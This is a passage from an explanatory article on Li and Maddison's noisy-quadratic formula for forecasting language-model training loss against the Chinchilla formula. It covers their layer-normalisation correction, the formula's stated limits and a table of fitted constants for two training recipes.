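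The batch-size results are weaker. The Chinchilla formula gives the same answer for every batch size, so it is easy to beat, but the Noisy Quadratic System barely beat it on the Llama-style runs. The gap is clearer in squared error, with typical errors of 9% for the Noisy Quadratic System and 14% for the Chinchilla formula.

A developer can also use the formula to plan a run. After fitting it to runs of up to 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, Li and Maddison used it to choose p, B and T at 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, with an added limit on time, memory or data. The choices were close to the best among the runs they had trained, though this extrapolation was much shorter than the one in the main test.

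### What the formula needed and where it fails

The seven-constant formula predicted large-batch runs well but small-batch runs badly. Li and Maddison traced the problem to layer normalisation, a standard component of language models that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed size. Because of this, scaling up the weights hardly changes the output, and a step of a given size has less effect when the weights are large. They therefore made the learning rate inversely proportional to the squared length of the weight vector and updated it during the simulated run.

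This adds an eighth constant, the initial squared length. Numerical problems prevented them from fitting it together with the other seven, so they set it to 0.0004 per parameter to match the usual random initialisation. They left the runs most affected by layer normalisation out of the main fit.

With the correction, the formula no longer describes linear regression. Each mode of a linearised network learns at a fixed rate, but in the corrected formula the rate depends on how far the weights have moved. Good small-batch forecasts therefore needed a nonlinear effect, although a simple one that slows all modes by the same factor.

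In early experiments, changing the initial learning rate affected the predicted loss more than the actual loss of language models. The formula does not yet show how to adjust the learning rate as models grow. It also does not cover repeated passes over the data or mixtures of data sources.

The fitted constants are hard to read as properties of a kernel. Li and Maddison fitted the Pythia-style models under two training recipes:

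| Constant | Plain gradient descent, constant learning rate | Adam, decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue exponent a | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Target exponent b | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Irreducible error E₀ | 1.12 | 0.45 |

E₀ is meant to be the best loss the model family can reach, so it should depend little on the optimiser, yet it differs by a factor of 2.5. When b is this close to 1, the approximation error falls so slowly with p that it looks much like a constant over the available sizes. A larger E₀ can therefore offset a smaller approximation error, or the reverse, with little effect on the fit's forecasts.

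Both values of a are below 1, so if the power law continued indefinitely, the eigenvalues would have an infinite sum, which is impossible for a bounded kernel. Both are also far below the 2.0 measured for the image networks' starting kernels, although the architecture, data and loss all differ. Feature learning lowers the apparent exponent, and Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step size separately, could lower it too. Separating these causes would require measuring a kernel on the language models themselves and comparing it with the fitted spectrum, because the losses alone are not enough.
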